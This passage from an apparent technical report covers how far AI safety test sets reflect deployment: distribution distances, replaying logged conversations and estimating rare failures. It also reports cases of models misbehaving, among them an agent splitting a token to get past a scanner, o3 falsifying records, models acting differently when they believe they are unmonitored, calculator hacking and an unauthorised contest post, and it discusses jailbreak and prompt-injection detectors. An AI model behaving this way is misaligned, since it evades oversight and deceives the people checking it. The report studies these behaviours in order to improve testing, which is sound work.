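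A few very long runs can contain most of an agent's activity, so matching the average run length isn't enough. Suppose 95 of every 100 runs take 20 steps and five take 1,000. A test that stops every run at 100 steps would complete 95% of them but leave out about two thirds of the steps taken in real use. It makes sense to report failure rates separately for short, medium and long runs, along with each group's share of traffic.

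Starting from the middle of a recorded run gives the candidate a long history without having to generate a new one, and testers can check whether it still follows an early instruction. However, as with chats, the old model produced that history, so it won't contain any small unauthorised changes that the candidate would have made and later tried to cover up. Some test runs therefore have to start from the beginning.

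Long runs are also the hardest to simulate. If 1% of a simulator's results are noticeably wrong, about 95% of runs with 300 simulated calls will contain at least one wrong result. An average realism score may hide this, so a developer should also calculate a separate score for long runs.

### Tests built from incidents

After pausing the long-running model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial tests. Because these tests are based on real incidents, nobody has to guess that an agent might split a token to get past a scanner. They also preserve the run's length and the obstacle that provoked the failure.

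OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests led to safer behaviour in use, and that it saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the first weeks after restoring access. But OpenAI had also added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it, and had given users more control. It doesn't report the effect of each change separately.

Like any set of hard prompts, tests built from incidents don't by themselves show how often an agent fails in deployment. To estimate that, the developer can count how often the triggering situation, such as a scanner blocking an agent late in a long task, occurs in real runs. Multiplying that frequency by the failure rate on the test gives the situation's contribution to the overall failure rate.

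OpenAI also replayed a small set of environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It cautions that a replay may not lead to the same action every time, because models behave randomly and the reconstructed environment is imperfect. If a bad action recurs in 40% of replays, three replays in a row will be clean about 22% of the time even without a fix. The developer therefore also has to replay the incident many times with the original model and the old safeguards to measure how often the action recurs.

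## Measuring how close the test set is to deployment

The failure rate on a test set built from logs, replays or simulated users applies to deployment only to the extent that the test inputs resemble real ones. A developer can check the resemblance by comparing how much of the test set and of production traffic falls in each usage cluster, training a classifier to tell the two apart, asking the model whether it is being tested, or comparing forecast failure rates with actual ones after release. A test set can pass all of these checks and still differ from deployment.

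Only the comparison after release uses real traffic from the new model. The other checks have to use recent production traffic from the old model, so a test set can pass them all and still fail to reflect how people will use the new one.

### Comparing cluster shares

Statisticians often measure the gap between two distributions by the total variation distance. For any group of inputs A, let P(A) be the share of deployment inputs that fall in A, and Q(A) the share of test inputs that do. Then

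distance = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| for any group A

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. To calculate it, we can add up the gaps for every separate kind of input and halve the total. The halving is needed because a test set with too much of one kind must have too little of another, which counts each mismatch twice. For the invented test set used earlier to illustrate coverage, the gaps are as follows:

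| Cluster | Share of traffic | Share of test set | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging code | 40% | 60% | 20 |
| Drafting e-mails | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Homework help | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Reading legal documents | 9% | 0% | 9 |
| Medication questions | 3% | 0% | 3 |

The gaps add up to 40 points, so the distance is at least half of that, or 0.20. It could be larger because the gaps don't include differences within each cluster. If all the debugging items in the test set were about Python, but half of the real debugging requests were about other languages, the distance would be at least 0.40.

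Smaller clusters reveal more of these differences, but they also produce false ones. With two samples of 10,000 conversations from the same traffic, sorted into 50 equal clusters, chance alone would give a distance of about 0.04. With 5,000 clusters, the distance would be about 0.39. A developer can measure this baseline by splitting production traffic into two halves and comparing them, using the same sample sizes as in the test-set comparison. The split should be by user, because two halves that share users will look too similar. Only the part of the distance above the baseline is evidence of a mismatch.

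### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A classifier trained to tell test inputs from production inputs can find differences that topic clusters miss, such as spelling mistakes, punctuation or conversation length. The developer trains it on part of a sample of each and tests it on the rest. Balanced accuracy, a, is the average of the share of production inputs and the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Guessing gives 0.5, even if one sample is much larger than the other.

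Balanced accuracy translates directly into a distance. Let A be the group of inputs that the classifier labels "production". It is right on a share P(A) of the production inputs and on a share 1 − Q(A) of the test inputs, so

a = ½ × [P(A) + 1 − Q(A)]

which rearranges to P(A) − Q(A) = 2a − 1. The total variation distance is the largest such gap for any group, so it must be at least 2a − 1. A classifier with 60% balanced accuracy shows a distance of at least 0.20, and one with 95% shows at least 0.90. With 2,000 held-out inputs of each kind, the estimate of 0.20 would be uncertain by about 0.03 either way.

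A developer can also use the classifier to fix the test set, by reading the inputs it labels most confidently to see how the test set differs from production traffic. Sometimes the difference is trivial. For instance, if the developer de-identified the test set but not the production sample, the classifier may just learn to detect placeholders.

A classifier that does no better than chance sets no upper limit on the distance. The best possible classifier would have a balanced accuracy of (1 + distance) ÷ 2, but a developer can't know how close its own classifier comes to that. Suppose every real message contains a random ten-digit order number, and the test set uses only a randomly chosen half of the possible numbers. The distance is 0.5, but a classifier trained on 100,000 messages would be guessing, because it would almost never see the same number twice and so couldn't learn which half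 the test set uses. This difference is probably harmless, but a harmful one could be just as hard to find. A classifier that reads only the user's messages would also miss any difference in the system prompt or the tool results.

Williams and colleagues tested their simulated coding runs by showing a discriminator a real and a simulated ending side by side. Choosing between two endings is easier than judging one alone, so the same accuracy is weaker evidence that the distributions differ. If the distance is d, each ending has a chance of 1 − d of coming from the part that the two distributions share. The chance that both do is (1 − d)², and in that case the discriminator can only guess. Its accuracy, c, can therefore be at most 1 − ½(1 − d)², so d is at least 1 − √(2(1 − c)). Before the team gave the simulator more information, the discriminator was right 88.4% of the time, so the distance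 was at least 0.52. Afterwards it was right 50.5% of the time, which only shows that the distance was at least 0.005 and so rules out almost no values.

### Asking the model whether it is being tested

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the differences between the test set and deployment that matter most are the ones the model can detect. Williams and colleagues replayed prefixes from GPT-5.2's own traffic with GPT-5.2, and used three methods to look for signs that it recognised a test. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each finished conversation and labelled it as real traffic or a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and another looked for metagaming, OpenAI's term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen.

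| | Real traffic | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the conversation a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6× of real traffic | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |

The traditional tests included scheming scenarios, school mathematics competitions and programming tasks, and the detector recognised nearly all of them. It relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. The real conversations it wrongly flagged as tests mostly involved users trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

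The detector is a classifier too, so its results also give a minimum distance. It flagged at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests and 5.38% of the real ones, so those tests were at least 0.93 away from real traffic. The gap between replayed and real conversations was 0.26 percentage points, which could prove a minimum distance of no more than 0.0026. The detector also read the model's replies, so these distances are between whole conversations.

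The result is good evidence that replays lack the crude signs of a test, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaved the same way in both settings. The earlier harassment figures suggest it didn't, since these replays underestimated the real rate by about a third. A simulation can change how often a model fails without looking like a test, for example because a tool works differently. The flag rates are too coarse to rule out such changes. Even a gap of 0.26 points is 260 conversations per 100,000, several times the rate of most failures in the study. Two sets with the same flag rate may also have flags on different conversations.

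This was also an easy case for replay, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A candidate model might detect that the old model's replies differ from its own, and testing only the old model can't show whether this happens.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can also miss metagaming if the model has learned not to write it down. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model could falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of training and the released version, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned to act well for the right reasons or learned to leave this kind of reasoning out of what it writes.

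A model's beliefs about oversight can affect its behaviour even if it can't tell a test from real use. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works where data retention is sensitive and concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions. If it behaves well only when it expects monitoring, it may behave well in both ordinary tests and ordinary chats but misbehave where it expects no monitoring. Williams and colleagues excluded Temporary Chats and ChatGPT Enterprise from their sample, so if a model can recognise such settings, neither the replays nor the matching production figures would show how it behaves there.

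### Rewriting tests to look real

Developers without suitable logs could try to remove the signs of a test from the inputs they have. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025) tried this on 371 role-play scenarios. They used a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to score how much each prompt resembled real use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven versions of each prompt that sounded more natural, and the team kept the highest-scoring version, or the original if none scored higher.

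Targeted rewriting raised the share of prompts that the probe classed as deployment-like from 14.8% to 26.4%, while random changes to the sentences raised it only to 15.1%. The probe still classed nearly three quarters of the rewritten prompts as test-like, but the behaviour of most of the six models changed a lot. On average, deceptive answers fell by 25 percentage points, while honest answers and refusals each rose by about 13.

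Xiong and colleagues conclude that models are more deceptive when they think they are being tested, which is the reverse of the usual worry. Their own example suggests another explanation. The original prompt tells the model to play an employee who spreads rumours about a colleague called Emily. In the rewritten version, a user competing with Emily for a promotion asks what to say to make others doubt her work. A model might reasonably play a liar in a scene but refuse to help someone smear a real colleague. The team checked all 371 rewrites by hand to confirm that they kept the original intent, but in this example, at least, the request is different. A developer who rewrites a test should therefore have people check whether both versions ask for the same thing.

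The team also selected the rewrites using the same probe that measured their realism. A rewrite can score well just because it suits that probe, as early versions of UserLM-2.0 suited a fixed detector. Using a new classifier to compare the rewrites with real messages would be a better check.

### Comparing forecasts with real rates

The check after release measures the error that developers care about, in the real product with real users. But it covers only the behaviours that the graders track, and by then users have already encountered the failures. A close match can also be partly luck, since errors from the simulated environment and from old prefixes can cancel out.

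The gap between a behaviour's forecast and real rates also sets a minimum for the distance between the test and deployment distributions of whole conversations. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was too low by 33.5 per 100,000 turns, so a distance of 0.00034 would be enough to make a forecast wrong by a factor of 21. No realistic classifier test could detect a distance that small. Measuring accuracy finely enough would take roughly 20 million held-out inputs of each kind for a classifier that labels about half of all inputs "production".

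### What distance does to a clean result

Small distances do the most damage when a developer wants to claim that a failure is very rare. Suppose a test of 1,000,000 independent inputs produces no failures. If the model's true failure rate on the test distribution is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)^1,000,000. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − r)^1,000,000 = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ 1,000,000

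The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the same rule gives a limit of about 3 ÷ n for any large number n of inputs. The limit rises if the inputs aren't independent. With the design effect of 5 from the earlier example of heavy users, a million turns carry about as much information as 200,000 independent ones, so the limit would be about 15 per million. The limit also rises if the grader misses failures, and it doubles if the grader catches only half of them.

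So far, this limit applies only to the test distribution. To extend it to deployment, let p(x) and q(x) be how common an input x is in deployment and in the test, and let f(x) be the model's chance of failing on it. The difference between the two failure rates is

deployment rate − test rate = sum over all inputs of [p(x) − q(x)] × f(x)

The deployment failure rate exceeds the test failure rate by the most when the model always fails on inputs that are more common in deployment and never fails on the others. The difference then equals the total variation distance, so the deployment failure rate can be no higher than the test failure rate plus that distance. With a distance of 0.01, the guaranteed limit rises from 0.0003% to 1.0003%, more than 3,000 times as high.

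This could happen if 1% of real requests were dictated aloud, the test set contained only typed ones, and the model failed on every dictated request. Real models seldom fail that consistently. If the developer could also assume that the model fails at most 5% of the time on any input, the distance would add at most 0.05 × 0.01, and the limit would be about 500 per million. But this is another assumption about inputs the developer hasn't tested.

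A different kind of assumption gives a much lower limit. The density ratio, p(x) ÷ q(x), shows how many times as common an input is in deployment as in the test. If it is never more than 5, then

deployment rate = sum of p(x) × f(x) ≤ 5 × sum of q(x) × f(x)

so the deployment rate is at most five times the test rate, or 15 per million.

| Assumption about deployment | 95% limit after 1 million clean inputs | After 10 million |
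|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as the test | 3 per million | 0.3 per million |
| No input more than 5 times as common | 15 per million | 1.5 per million |
| Distance of at most 0.01 | about 10,003 per million | about 10,000 per million |

More testing helps under the density-ratio assumption because every kind of deployment input also appears in the test, even if less often. It barely changes the distance-based limit, because the test might never include the inputs on which the model fails.

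A developer can train a classifier to estimate the density ratio for each input it has, which is how many times as common the input is in production as in the test set. If the developer trains it on equal numbers of test and production inputs, and it gives an input an 80% chance of being from production, that input should be about four times as common in production as in the test set (80 ÷ 20). This works only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. In the table of clusters above, the ratio is 1.8 for homework help and infinite for legal documents and medication questions, because the test set has none.

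The two approaches can be combined when the ratio is small for most of the traffic. If the ratio is at most 5 for all but 0.1% of deployment inputs, the limit is 15 per million plus 1,000 per million for the remaining 0.1%. That 0.1% accounts for nearly all of the limit.

The developer cannot verify either assumption for inputs that appeared in neither sample. A use that is absent from a million production conversations is probably rarer than 3 per million, but there may be thousands of such uses. In the earlier Good-Turing example, unseen uses together made up about 1.2% of traffic. Without examples of these uses, the developer cannot tell whether the test distribution would ever produce them or how the model would respond. A claim such as "below 15 per million" therefore always depends partly on judgement about what people might do, and the developer should state the assumption next to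 the number.

### How common a failure must be for an audit to find it

The limits above apply to a failure a grader already checks for. Williams and colleagues also wanted to claim that GPT-5.4 had shown no new type of misalignment above a certain rate in real use. This required a rule for failures nobody had yet described, so they assumed their audit would detect any new type that occurred at least 10 times in their sample of about 700,000 conversations.

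The obvious threshold would be 10 in 700,000, or 1.4 per 100,000. But a type with exactly that rate would occur fewer than 10 times in almost half of all samples, just by chance. The team wanted the overall chance of missing a type above the threshold to be at most 5%, and allowed for up to 10 new types. It therefore gave each type a tenth of the allowance:

chance of fewer than 10 occurrences ≤ 5% ÷ 10 = 0.5%

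A type meets this condition if it occurs 20 times on average in a sample of this size. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000, or about 2.9 per 100,000. With only one possible new type, it would have been about 2.2. The audit found no new type, so the team's claim covers types of failure that occur at a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 or higher. On a service with ten million assistant turns a day, a type just below the threshold could occur nearly 290 times a day.

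The calculation accounts for sampling chance but assumes that the audit notices every type present in the sample. If the audit had a 30% chance of overlooking a type no matter how often it occurred, no sample size would reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. There is little evidence of how reliable the audit is, because the team could check it on only one new type, calculator hacking, which was found in retrospect. A developer could learn more by planting invented failures of several kinds in a sample and counting how many the audit finds.

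The same rule gives a higher threshold for smaller samples. With 200,000 replayed conversations, it would be 10 per 100,000.

### Failures too rare to sample

A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, as in the earlier example, will appear 0.1 times on average in a random sample of 1 million. The chance of seeing at least one is slightly lower than that average, because a few samples will contain two or more:

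1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

To have a 95% chance of seeing an event that occurs once in 10 million conversations, you would need to sample about 30 million. Seeing it ten times with the reliability OpenAI wanted would take 200 million. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample with no failures can't distinguish a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers plain sampling infeasible for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

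A failure can be this rare in two ways. A model might have a one-in-ten-million chance of giving a catastrophic reply to every ordinary message, or it might fail every time on one message in ten million. Researchers have made much more progress on the first kind, which is rare because a model's replies vary, since they can study it with inputs they already have.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so once in 10, with each harmful reply a thousand times more likely. About 50 of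 500 samples from the altered model would then be harmful, each with a weight of 1/1,000. Dividing their total weight by 500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. The same number of samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful replies.

On harmful requests and on questions that invite flattery or made-up answers, the method matched ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples. The experiments also show that testing only one reply per request can miss harmful behavior. When Llama 3.1 8B gave its single most likely reply to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the replies were harmful. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74% of them harmfully at least once.

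Small changes in wording can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. One request, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply from Phi-4. The worst of its 25 rephrasings, which asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", had a 19% chance. This is an extreme case, but both versions would fall in the same topic cluster. A test set could therefore match the cluster shares of real traffic exactly and still give the wrong failure rate because its requests are worded differently from those of users.

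The method needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate. It also works on a fixed list of inputs. Angell and colleagues used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen requests, with good results, but they split the rephrased requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear on both sides of the split. They call estimates based on realistic user prompts a valuable next step.

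Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen with more inputs than the developer has tested. They estimate each request's elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and look at how the highest values grow as the number of requests increases. They fit a line to the ten highest values on a transformed scale and extend it. On this scale, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent of the highest probability by the same factor. In an invented example, that factor is two thirds:

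| Number of requests | Typical highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁷, or about 1 in 500 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁸, or about 1 in 60 |

A developer who sees no failures in 1,000 test requests could still predict that one of the next 100,000 will be fairly risky. Jones and colleagues tested this on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that takes little compute, so harmful answers worded differently didn't count. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test.

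The forecasts assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say they did not study shifts between the two, and that real attackers may adapt to the model. The forecasts also assume that the line keeps its shape beyond the tested range. If a model fails only when a message contains a particular trigger phrase, tests without that phrase would give no warning, because their messages could all have elicitation probabilities near zero.

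Newer methods can estimate much smaller probabilities, but under narrower conditions. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event and then correct the estimate with weights, as Angell and colleagues do. They estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for fixed prompts on two small models. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

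Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, vary the prompts instead and don't need the target model's weights. Their method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, then 0.1% of prompts produce an extremely long reply. At each step, the method generates new prompts similar to those that reached it. But the prompts are strings of tokens built from random numbers, and the probabilities changed substantially when the team used a different model to build the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their results as reference measures for comparing models, not as estimates of how often a failure will occur in deployment.

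A developer with real prefixes and access to the weights could combine the two kinds of evidence by estimating the failure probability for each prefix in a random sample and averaging the results. With 10,000 prefixes and 500 replies to each, this would take 5 million replies. The average could reveal a one-in-ten-million chance of failure that is spread across ordinary conversations, if importance sampling works for probabilities that low on the candidate model. If the model fails every time on one prefix in ten million, there is a 99.9% chance that the sample contains no such prefix.

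## How quickly the test set goes out of date

A developer who tests a June release on conversations sampled in January is using January's requests to predict June's failures. The size of the error depends on what changes in between. Some changes only require reweighting the old test items, while others leave those items of little use.

### Why test sets age

The simplest change is in how often people use the system for each purpose. Suppose the system fails on 200 of every 100,000 turns about medication and on 10 of every 100,000 other turns. Over a few months, medication turns grow from 0.5% of traffic to 5%.

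| | Failure rate per 100,000 | Contribution when medication is 0.5% of traffic | Contribution when it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication questions | 200 | 1 | 10 |
| Everything else | 10 | 9.95 | 9.5 |
| All traffic | | 10.95 | 19.5 |

The overall rate rises from about 11 to 19.5 per 100,000, although the model handles each kind of request as before. A forecast from the old sample would be too low by a factor of 1.8. If the test set already contains enough medication questions, the developer can correct the forecast by reweighting the existing questions, without collecting new ones.

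New tools cause more trouble. Once a product has a calendar tool, the model can falsely claim to have booked a meeting. Few old prefixes contain booking requests, because most users had no reason to make them before the tool existed, so there are few relevant examples to reweight. Williams and colleagues list new applications, third-party tools, connectors, world events and seasonal changes among the things that can make past traffic unrepresentative.

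The new model can change what people ask. Users who discover that it can audit a whole spreadsheet may ask for that instead of pasting in single formulas. A release to a small group is the earliest chance to sample these new requests.

Attackers also change their requests, but they do so to find inputs that make the model fail. Their effect on the failure rate can be much larger and needs to be treated separately.

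Finally, test items can leak into training. The ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's study came from users who let the company use their data to improve its models, so those conversations could in principle also be training data. A candidate model that has trained on a corrected reply to a test prefix will probably do better on that prefix than on similar new ones. A developer can prevent this by setting aside a random group of users whose conversations never enter training. It can check for a leak by comparing failure rates, within the same clusters, on items from before and after the training data's cutoff date.

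An agent with web access can also find answers during the test. OpenAI gives an example in which its model posted a solution to a public programming contest without authorisation, and other contestants copied it. When the company Prime Intellect later tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, Opus found the solution, built on it and credited it, so its score depended partly on another model's work.

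### Failure rates from week to week

Williams and colleagues plotted weekly failure rates in real ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They dropped weeks with less than half the usual sample and left out GPT-5.4 because the data covered too little of its deployment. For each category of failure, they compared how much the rate varied during one model's deployment with how much it changed between models.

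The median variation within a deployment was larger than the median change between successive models, but above the 75th percentile the changes between models were larger. For a typical category, the choice of weeks to sample may therefore matter as much as the choice of model. A developer who relied only on last month's rates would still miss the largest changes, which came with new models.

Some of the weekly variation must be chance. If failures in a category occur at a rate of 10 per 100,000 turns, a weekly sample of 50,000 turns contains five on average. Chance alone would produce three or fewer in about a quarter of weeks, and eight or more in about one week in eight.

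OpenAI also changed the product during these weeks, and Williams and colleagues warn that the changes, including updates to the system prompt, confound the comparison. For example, the rate of invented sources might fall because OpenAI rewrote the system prompt to discourage them or because users asked for fewer sources.

A developer can separate the two effects by replaying each week's prefixes under each week's product settings, with the same model throughout. Here is an invented result, in failures per 100,000 turns:

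| | Week 1 settings | Week 6 settings |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 prefixes | 20 | 14 |
| Week 6 prefixes | 30 | 21 |

Users' requests had become riskier by half, but a better system prompt had cut failures by 30%, so the rate in live traffic would have gone only from 20 to 21. A developer who saw little change and kept the week 1 prefixes would forecast a rate of 14 under the new settings, when the real rate is 21.

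### Recent prefixes or a long window

Sampling from a long period gives broader coverage and makes the test less dependent on one season, but the latest traffic is closer to what the new model will receive. Williams and colleagues chose long windows for their forecasts, but after seeing the weekly data they suggested that recent prefixes might have been better. Their evidence is tentative because it comes from the same confounded comparison.

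The prefixes for the GPT-5.4 forecast ended between 11 December and 31 January, and the team compared the forecast with traffic from 12 to 26 March, so the prefixes were about six to fifteen weeks older than the conversations they stood in for. The prefix error was still at most about 2.5×, and ageing may explain only part of it, so the forecasts for these 20 categories remained usable after a delay of a few months. Even WildChat's much older conversations gave usable rough estimates, except for failures that depend on tools.

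A developer can use different time windows for different estimates. Estimating the share of each cluster takes only a few thousand conversations, which can all come from last week. Estimating the rate of a rare failure within a cluster takes far more, so the developer can draw those conversations from several months and weight them by last week's shares. This works as long as requests within a cluster haven't changed much.

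### How fast usage changes

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorts conversations by the tasks in O*NET, a US government list of what each occupation involves, and separately labels them as work, personal use or coursework. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) compared a million conversations from Claude.ai, its consumer product, with the sample from three months earlier.

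| Share of Claude.ai conversations | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks | 24% | 19% |
| Personal use | 35% | 42% |
| Coursework | 19% | 12% |

Personal use rose seven percentage points and coursework fell seven, so the total variation distance between the two months was at least 0.07. Anthropic attributes part of the rise in personal use to a wave of new sign-ups and part of the fall in coursework to winter holidays. The increase from sign-ups may last, but the holidays are temporary, so a developer who used February's weights in a test for a May release would probably include too little coursework.

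Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, so the change over these three months was mostly in each task's share of traffic. Reweighting the test set can correct for that. But O*NET tasks are broad, so this comparison would miss a new kind of request within an existing task.

An influx of beginners may also raise the failure rate within a topic cluster while the cluster's share stays the same. Anthropic found that conversations succeeded more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. Among people doing the same tasks, the gap was still three to four percentage points, although Claude itself judged success.

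Some uses move to another product. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's API, partly because programmers moved to the coding agent Claude Code. A test set drawn only from Claude.ai would have shown coding declining. Claude Code also splits a job into many small calls that count as separate tasks, so API shares aren't directly comparable with Claude.ai shares.

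The form of a request can change with the product. In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the median conversation producing a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, its product for longer office tasks, while the median such session in Claude Code had a single human prompt. A test set could therefore include the right number of blog posts but have conversations of the wrong length.

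### Weekends, deadlines and changes of method

The June edition uses continuous sampling, which reveals shorter cycles. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, a difference about twice as large as the change between November and February. On this measure, a Monday-to-Friday sample would therefore differ more from weekend traffic than a three-month-old sample covering whole weeks would differ from current traffic.

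Deadlines cause even sharper changes. On 14 April, the day before US tax returns were due, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. An eightfold increase would take a use from 0.5% of traffic to 4%, a rise nearly as large as the one in the medication example. For testing predictable peaks like this one, conversations from the previous April may be more useful than those from the previous month.

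Changes of method make longer comparisons unreliable. Before June, each edition used a seven-day sample. The June edition also reports chat and Cowork together, so its figures for personal use are not comparable with the earlier series, which reached 42% in February. The task categories changed too. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of third-party notes, the March edition switched from the 2010 version of the occupation codes to the 2019 version. This switch could explain part of the drop from 24% to 19%.

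Figures with similar labels can also measure different things. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that 36% of Claude.ai use in the September 2025 edition involved coding, and the March edition gives 35% for computer and mathematical tasks. These figures evidently describe different categories, so the small difference between them doesn't show how much usage changed. If the computer and mathematical share had fallen by 18% since August, it must have started at about 43%, not 36%.

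Anthropic's *Economic Research* page describes the ten most common tasks' 24% share of usage in November as a slight increase on the previous edition, but by February the share had fallen by five points. Someone extending the earlier trend would have expected it to keep rising.

A developer with its own logs can avoid most of these problems by classifying the same old sample with both the old and new methods. Any difference between the two results comes from the method, and the developer can subtract it from the apparent change in use.

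### How old defences fare against new attacks

Researchers can measure how much attacks change by training a detector on early attacks and testing it on later ones. If the detector starts missing attacks, the later ones no longer resemble the ones it was trained on, and a test set as old as the training data would also lack these newer attacks.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

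They then retrained the detector every week. A person had labelled only the first month, and after that the detector's own verdicts on each week's messages served as the labels for the next round. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless messages raised a false alarm, the results were:

| | Jailbreaks caught, overall | Jailbreaks caught, last month |
|---|---|---|
| Trained once | 95.8% | 94.5% |
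| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.7% | 99.7% |

A model retrained weekly on human labels also caught 99.7% overall, so the free labels were just as good. Retraining monthly worked equally well in the last month.

The method needed a good initial detector, though. When people labelled only the first week and the team allowed 0.3% false alarms, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.3%, compared with 99.8% when retrained on human labels. With retraining every two months, it caught 95.5%, no better than with no retraining.

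The retrained detector also did badly on kinds of attack that were absent from the data, catching only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods. A second system, which tests whether a suspicious message makes a model answer other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%. This test depends on an attack's effect instead of its wording, so the system is better suited to finding new kinds, but it was worse on familiar attacks and raised more false alarms.

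These results probably make ageing look slower than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from 76 distinct attacks taken from one website. Piet and colleagues used each attack's votes on the site to simulate how often people would use it, and attached different harmful requests to it. A detector that has learned one of the 76 will easily detect later copies of it. The study also covered only general-purpose, handwritten attacks that worked in a single message, and it assumed that attackers did not know about the detector.

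### Evidence from malicious software

Software security has longer records of real attacks. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) tested detectors with fixed settings on malicious packages from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Most of the packages were published between 2021 and 2025.

| Detector | Share of malicious packages caught |
|---|---|
| SAP_DT | 87% in 2021, 39% in 2023 |
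| ProfMal | 90% in 2021, 66% in 2023 |
| Cerebro | 77% in 2022, 27% in 2024–2025 |
| IntelGuard | above 91% from 2021 onwards |
| Packj_static | above 97% throughout |

Attacks from the same years defeated some detectors and hardly affected others, so the age of a test set does not by itself determine how wrong its results will be. Several detectors that relied on machine learning got worse between 2022 and 2023, even though the malicious code became simpler and less disguised. The detection rate of another detector, GENIE, moved up and down between 4% and 72%, so comparing two years could have shown either a sharp fall or a sharp rise, depending on the years chosen.

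Similar gaps appear when the attacks come from a new source. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested two ready-made detectors of malicious prompts on a varied set of prompts. One caught only 8% of indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. The other caught 99.8% of attacks overall but flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts.

Developers can miss this weakness if they split a dataset at random, because the training and test sets then contain the same kinds of attack. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites work in which detectors scored several points higher on random splits than on datasets left out of training entirely. A developer can measure ageing by training on attacks from before a certain date and testing on later ones.

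Attacks can also become more common without becoming more sophisticated. Google repeatedly scanned an archive of the public web, which leaves out the major social media sites, for hidden instructions aimed at AI systems. It found 32% more malicious ones in February 2026 than in November 2025, and most were crude. A rise like this could make a web-browsing agent fail more often even if each attack were no more likely to succeed than before.

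### Attackers who react to the defence

Logged attacks can show how often past attackers would succeed against a new model, but attackers who learn how the new model behaves and change their approach may succeed more often.

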